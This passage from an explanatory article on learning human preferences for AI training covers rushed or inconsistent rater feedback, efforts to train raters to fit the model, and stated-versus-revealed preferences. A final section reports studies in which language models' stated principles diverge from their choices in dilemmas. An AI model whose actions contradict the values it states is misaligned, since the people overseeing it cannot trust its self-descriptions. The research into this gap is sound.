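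A driver may prefer slower driving because they don't trust the car, rather than because they care more about safety. If the driver believes the car is twice as likely to crash as it really is, a learner that uses the real risks will fit a safety weight of 82 instead of 70. Shaheen and colleagues found the same problem with beliefs about slippery ground, but here the driver doubts the machine that will act on the feedback.

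Dandekar and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a program crossed a grid with cliffs in it and sometimes moved at random. Training usually worked best when the simulated raters knew how unreliable the program was. When half of its moves were random, the average score was −7.36 with raters who knew this and −8.45 with raters who assumed it moved flawlessly. When 10% of its moves were random, however, training worked better with raters who assumed it moved flawlessly.

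### Answers without a settled opinion

All of these methods assume that the person has a preference to discover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many answers used to train AI systems don't reflect a preference. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who reported in 1964 that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Researchers use the term non-attitudes for answers people give without a real opinion, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

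The researchers tested this by looking for cases in which the same person rated nearly the same thing twice. They used PRISM, the dataset in which stated priorities didn't help predict ratings, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI system were. Both use 100-point scales. A language model found pairs of items with similar meanings, and the researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its ratings differed by at least 15 points. This was true of 20% of the 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of the 673 pairs in PluriHarms.

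In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the person gave different ratings to the same answer to the same message. One participant gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes and 14 (32%) as preferences people constructed on the spot. Most of the rest looked like misunderstandings of the task.

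The 57% is a share of the inconsistent cases only, so it doesn't mean that most ratings lack an opinion behind them. The classification also depends partly on the content. An inconsistent rating of a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about, so it isn't surprising that all the inconsistent ratings of such content were classified that way. Participants may also have compared the greeting with the other answers on the screen, which could have been better on one occasion than on another.

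PluriHarms compared people's ratings of three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. In 17% of cases, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a differently worded version at 0.

These inconsistencies didn't cancel out, because people who were less consistent than the median rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful in 18.6% of cases. Part of the difference in ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing or downweighting these raters would produce a better reward model.

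They consider the objection that a more detailed model of noise would solve the problem. For example, a learner could estimate a separate β for each person and question, with a β of zero representing an answer that has no preference behind it. They reply that different kinds of inconsistency need different remedies, such as discarding the answer or rewriting the question. Both approaches require repeating questions, since a single answer can't show whether its β is zero.

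When the answers are choices, repeating a question doesn't reliably show whether time pressure changed them. The hurried driver who takes the short route 40% of the time will give different answers 48% of the time when asked the same question twice. So will a driver with stable preferences who finds the two routes almost equally good. And a driver who always takes the faster route in a hurry will give the same answer every time, even if they would never choose that route with time to think.

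### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

Researchers can try to bring people's answers closer to the preference model instead of changing the model to fit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a delivery game. Players lose a point for each move, gain one for each coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Participants learned these rules and then compared short stretches of play.

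There are at least two sensible ways to compare stretches of driving. One is by partial return, the total points each stretch earned. Another is by regret, how far the decisions in each stretch fell short of the best possible ones. A stretch in which the vehicle collects a coin while driving away from its destination may have the higher partial return but also the greater regret.

The difference matters for speed and safety because most dangerous trips end without a crash. If one car takes the short route and another takes the long one, 97.5% of the time neither has a collision. Someone who compares the outcomes will then prefer the short trip, which took 4 minutes instead of 7, but someone with a safety weight of 70 who compares the decisions will prefer the long one. A learner that treats comparisons of outcomes as comparisons of decisions will estimate that people give collisions very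 little weight.

In the first experiment, the screen displayed either the partial return or the regret of each stretch. Each group had about 40 people, and their answers moved significantly closer to whichever model the figures came from. This is only a demonstration, because calculating the figures requires knowing the goals that a learner is trying to discover.

The second approach, training people to calculate one of the two quantities, also moved their answers significantly. When people had to apply the training to a new game about a spaceship, it worked for partial return but not for regret, which people found more tiring to calculate. The third approach changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to one about immediate outcomes or good decisions. Only the question about outcomes had a significant effect, and it was small. These experiments had just 9 or 10 people per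 group.

In most cases, the learner also recovered the game's goals more often from the altered answers. But training people to use partial return worsened the learner's results, even though people followed the training. Answers can fit the assumed model better and still be less useful for learning what people want.

One objection is that this shapes the answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they are changing how people express their goals, not the goals themselves. That distinction is easy to keep in a game where everyone has learned the same scoring rules. But nobody has taught the driver how many minutes a percentage point of risk is worth, and a lesson on comparing routes could easily suggest an answer. Even a change of wording can have unintended effects. In a version of the game with random outcomes, the researchers meant the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to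 steer people towards a third model, but it significantly shifted their answers towards regret.

It seems reasonable to tell people whether they are judging the trip's outcome or the decision behind it, because otherwise they have to guess what the question means. Showing them a score that combines time and risk is much harder to justify. A researcher could check for undue influence by training a random half of the drivers and then letting everyone choose real routes without help. The training probably clarified the answers if the weights learned from the trained half predict those choices better, and probably distorted them if the weights predict worse.

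### Which signal should count

Suppose the driver says 70, the hurried choices imply 54, and the researcher has ruled out simple mistakes in the model. The literature contains several views on what a system should do next.

One option is to learn from behaviour. Hong and colleagues say the core of reward learning is the idea that behaviour is evidence of what people want, although they don't claim that people act perfectly on their goals. Choices can have real consequences, which makes them harder to fake than questionnaire answers, and they don't depend on what someone means by "safety". In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, earlier choices predicted later ones better than written instructions did. But a system that relies on behaviour will also learn habits and slips that people would rather not have.

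For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts on social media. The researchers asked each participant to design a feed for a fictional user. The participants found these feeds more satisfying and higher in quality than one designed to maximize engagement.

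Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia treat stated preferences as a stand-in for what people would choose after careful thought. They connect this to the philosopher Iason Gabriel's discussion of what people would want if they were rational and informed, and to what Morewedge and colleagues call "shoulds", choices that put long-term benefits first. They also cite Stray and colleagues, who argue for using survey answers to train feeds. On this view, the driver's 70 should count for more than what the driver does with two seconds to decide.

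People can state a priority without having to live with the result. Participants in the study designed feeds for someone else and never had to use them. The researchers deliberately selected people whose words and behaviour differed, and excluded four whose didn't, so the study can't show how common such gaps are. Drivers who say 70 may be describing the person they would like to be, and may be annoyed by a car that acts on that answer every morning.

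A third approach treats both numbers as imperfect measurements of the same value. Jeon and colleagues' formula for comparisons and demonstrations suggests a way to combine them, since it can treat a stated weight as one more choice. The simplest version is an average in which the more precise measurement counts for more. If the 70 has a standard error of 10 points and the 54 has a standard error of 5, the combined estimate is about 57. This method uses both measurements and shows how uncertain the result is.

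But the average is reliable only if neither number is systematically wrong. The 54 comes from a learner with the wrong β, so collecting more choices made in a hurry makes it more precise but not more accurate. If its standard error were 1 point, the combined estimate would fall to about 54 and the driver's own statement would hardly affect it.

The remaining option is to use neither number until the driver has had another chance to answer, since only the driver can say whether the short route was a slip, a response to an exam or what they really wanted. Ghafouri and colleagues come closest to this position, because they want researchers to check whether an answer reflects a preference before combining it with others. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who misunderstand the biases in people's behaviour or in their reports can be wrong about what people want without ever finding out.

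Asking again takes time, and the new answer is another statement with the same weaknesses as the first. The question may also create the preference it is supposed to measure, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. Still, a driver is better informed after seeing both the 70 and the 54.

Which decisions a system should learn from depends on how it will be used. A system that predicts whether hurried drivers will run a yellow light should learn from hurried drivers. A car that drives for someone doesn't have the driver's two-second limit, so it shouldn't copy the mistakes people make under that limit. The exam deadline still applies, so the car should account for the consequences of arriving late, but it should learn the driver's priorities from decisions made with time to think.

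### Collecting feedback from people in a hurry

To prepare for this, a developer collecting feedback should record any time limit on each answer, how long the person took and whether they ran out of time. The record should also include any arrival deadline and what the person believed about the risks and the car's abilities. An average response time, like the one Christiano and colleagues gave for their contractors, can't show which answers people rushed. Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling people about the system's known limitations and showing them its latest behaviour as training goes on, so that they judge the system as it is.

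The developer should then use these records in the model, and can fit it to hurried and unhurried choices together, as in the route task, to see whether hurry changes β, the weights or both.

Some of the judgements should be made without time pressure. In the original pair, if the learner knows both values of β, one unhurried choice (β = 10) provides as much information about the driver's safety weight as 11 hurried choices (β = 2). Even if the unhurried choice takes 10 seconds, the hurried ones take 22 seconds in total at two seconds each. Repeating a few of the questions also gives a rough check on consistency, and Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this takes far less work than repeating all of them.

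The developer can then show people what their choices imply. Few drivers would know what to make of a safety weight of 0.54, but they can say whether they would accept one more percentage point of collision risk to save 2.3 minutes. The same driver's stated weight implies 4.7 minutes. The screen can show both rates without saying which came from the choices, so that the driver doesn't feel obliged to defend either.

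The two rates lead to different decisions only when a shortcut saves between 2.3 and 4.7 minutes for each percentage point of risk it adds. The new choice, at 2.5 minutes per point, falls in this range. The developer can therefore show the driver only a few routes in this range, with no time limit, and ask which one the car should take and why.

What the developer should change depends on the driver's reason. If the driver was rushing, the hurried choices should count for less. If there was an exam, the weights can stay the same, but the model needs to include the deadline. If the driver really would accept the risk to save 2.3 minutes, the stated weight was wrong. Some drivers won't know, and the developer should let them say so rather than force a choice. The developer also needs to test the revised weights on routes the driver hasn't seen, because a driver can easily agree with a sentence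 on a screen that doesn't match what they would choose.

### People as a reference for AI systems

Researchers now also compare the priorities a language model states with the choices it makes. A model's score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. If its stated priorities and choices correlate at 0.5, it helps to know whether people would score 0.3 or 0.8 on the same task.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, show that the principles a language model states can easily differ from the choices it makes. They asked models about general principles and then gave them specific situations, with a forced choice between two answers each time. On average, the probability of following a principle changed by 37 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 36 points for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since overtaken by newer models.

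Some of these changes don't show that a model contradicted itself. One general question is whether people put physical attractiveness ahead of financial success when they choose a partner. In the specific version, the model plays Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and says which of two women he likes. A model could consistently answer that most people value looks and that Peter values money. In another pair of situations, a car can swerve to save five pedestrians, but it will hit one other person in the first situation and two in the second. A model that gives each value a fixed weight would change its answer if the second death were enough to outweigh the benefit of swerving, just as the driver takes some shortcuts and refuses others.

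Even the list of permitted answers can change the result. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated and acted rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in 24 language models. For the stated ranking, each model chose between pairs of values in the abstract. For the acted ranking, it chose what to do in 3,000 dilemmas, and the researchers worked out which values its choices favored.

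The comparison had three versions. In the first, the models had to choose a side both when comparing values in the abstract and in the dilemmas. In the second, they could answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends" in the abstract comparisons but still had to choose in the dilemmas. This raised the correlation between the rankings for many models. For Meta's LLaMA-3.1-405B, it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. In the third, the models could give neutral answers in both parts, and many correlations fell to around zero or below.

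Allowing neutral answers in the first part removed the comparisons in which a model had only a weak preference, because the researchers left those answers out of the rankings. The models' priorities hadn't improved or worsened between versions. Suppose someone states ten preferences, six strong and four little better than guesses, and later acts on five of the strong ones and two of the guesses, a 70% match. If the person can say "no preference" in place of the four guesses, the match rises to five out of six, or 83%.

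When neutral answers were allowed in the dilemmas too, some models gave them almost every time. That left too few decisions for a reliable ranking, so a correlation near zero doesn't mean that a model acts against its stated values. Answering "Depends" to a difficult dilemma may be reasonable, and the proportion of such answers is worth reporting separately.

A human reference value therefore has to come from people who do the same task as the language models, with the same options and scoring. The correlations that Morris and colleagues found wouldn't be suitable, because their participants chose homes and films, while the models ranked 16 abstract values. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with both people and models, since an unreliable measure lowers the correlation.

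Time pressure is harder to match, because a language model may produce a long answer within a two-second limit. Limiting how much the model can write before it chooses might have a similar effect, but that would need testing. It may be fairest to compare how much the agreement between stated priorities and choices drops when people have less time with how much it drops when a model can write less before choosing.

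Reminding a model of its priorities doesn't reliably close the gap, either. When Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas, agreement between the ranking and the model's choices improved for a few models and fell for many others. The route task could test whether hurried drivers would follow their stated priorities more closely with a dashboard note reading "You gave safety 70 points."

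Matching people's level of agreement between stated priorities and actions wouldn't make an AI system safe. A self-driving car whose only stated priority is speed, and which drives accordingly, would be perfectly consistent but dangerous. People's inconsistency under time pressure is also a poor standard for a machine that can take the time to check the collision figures.
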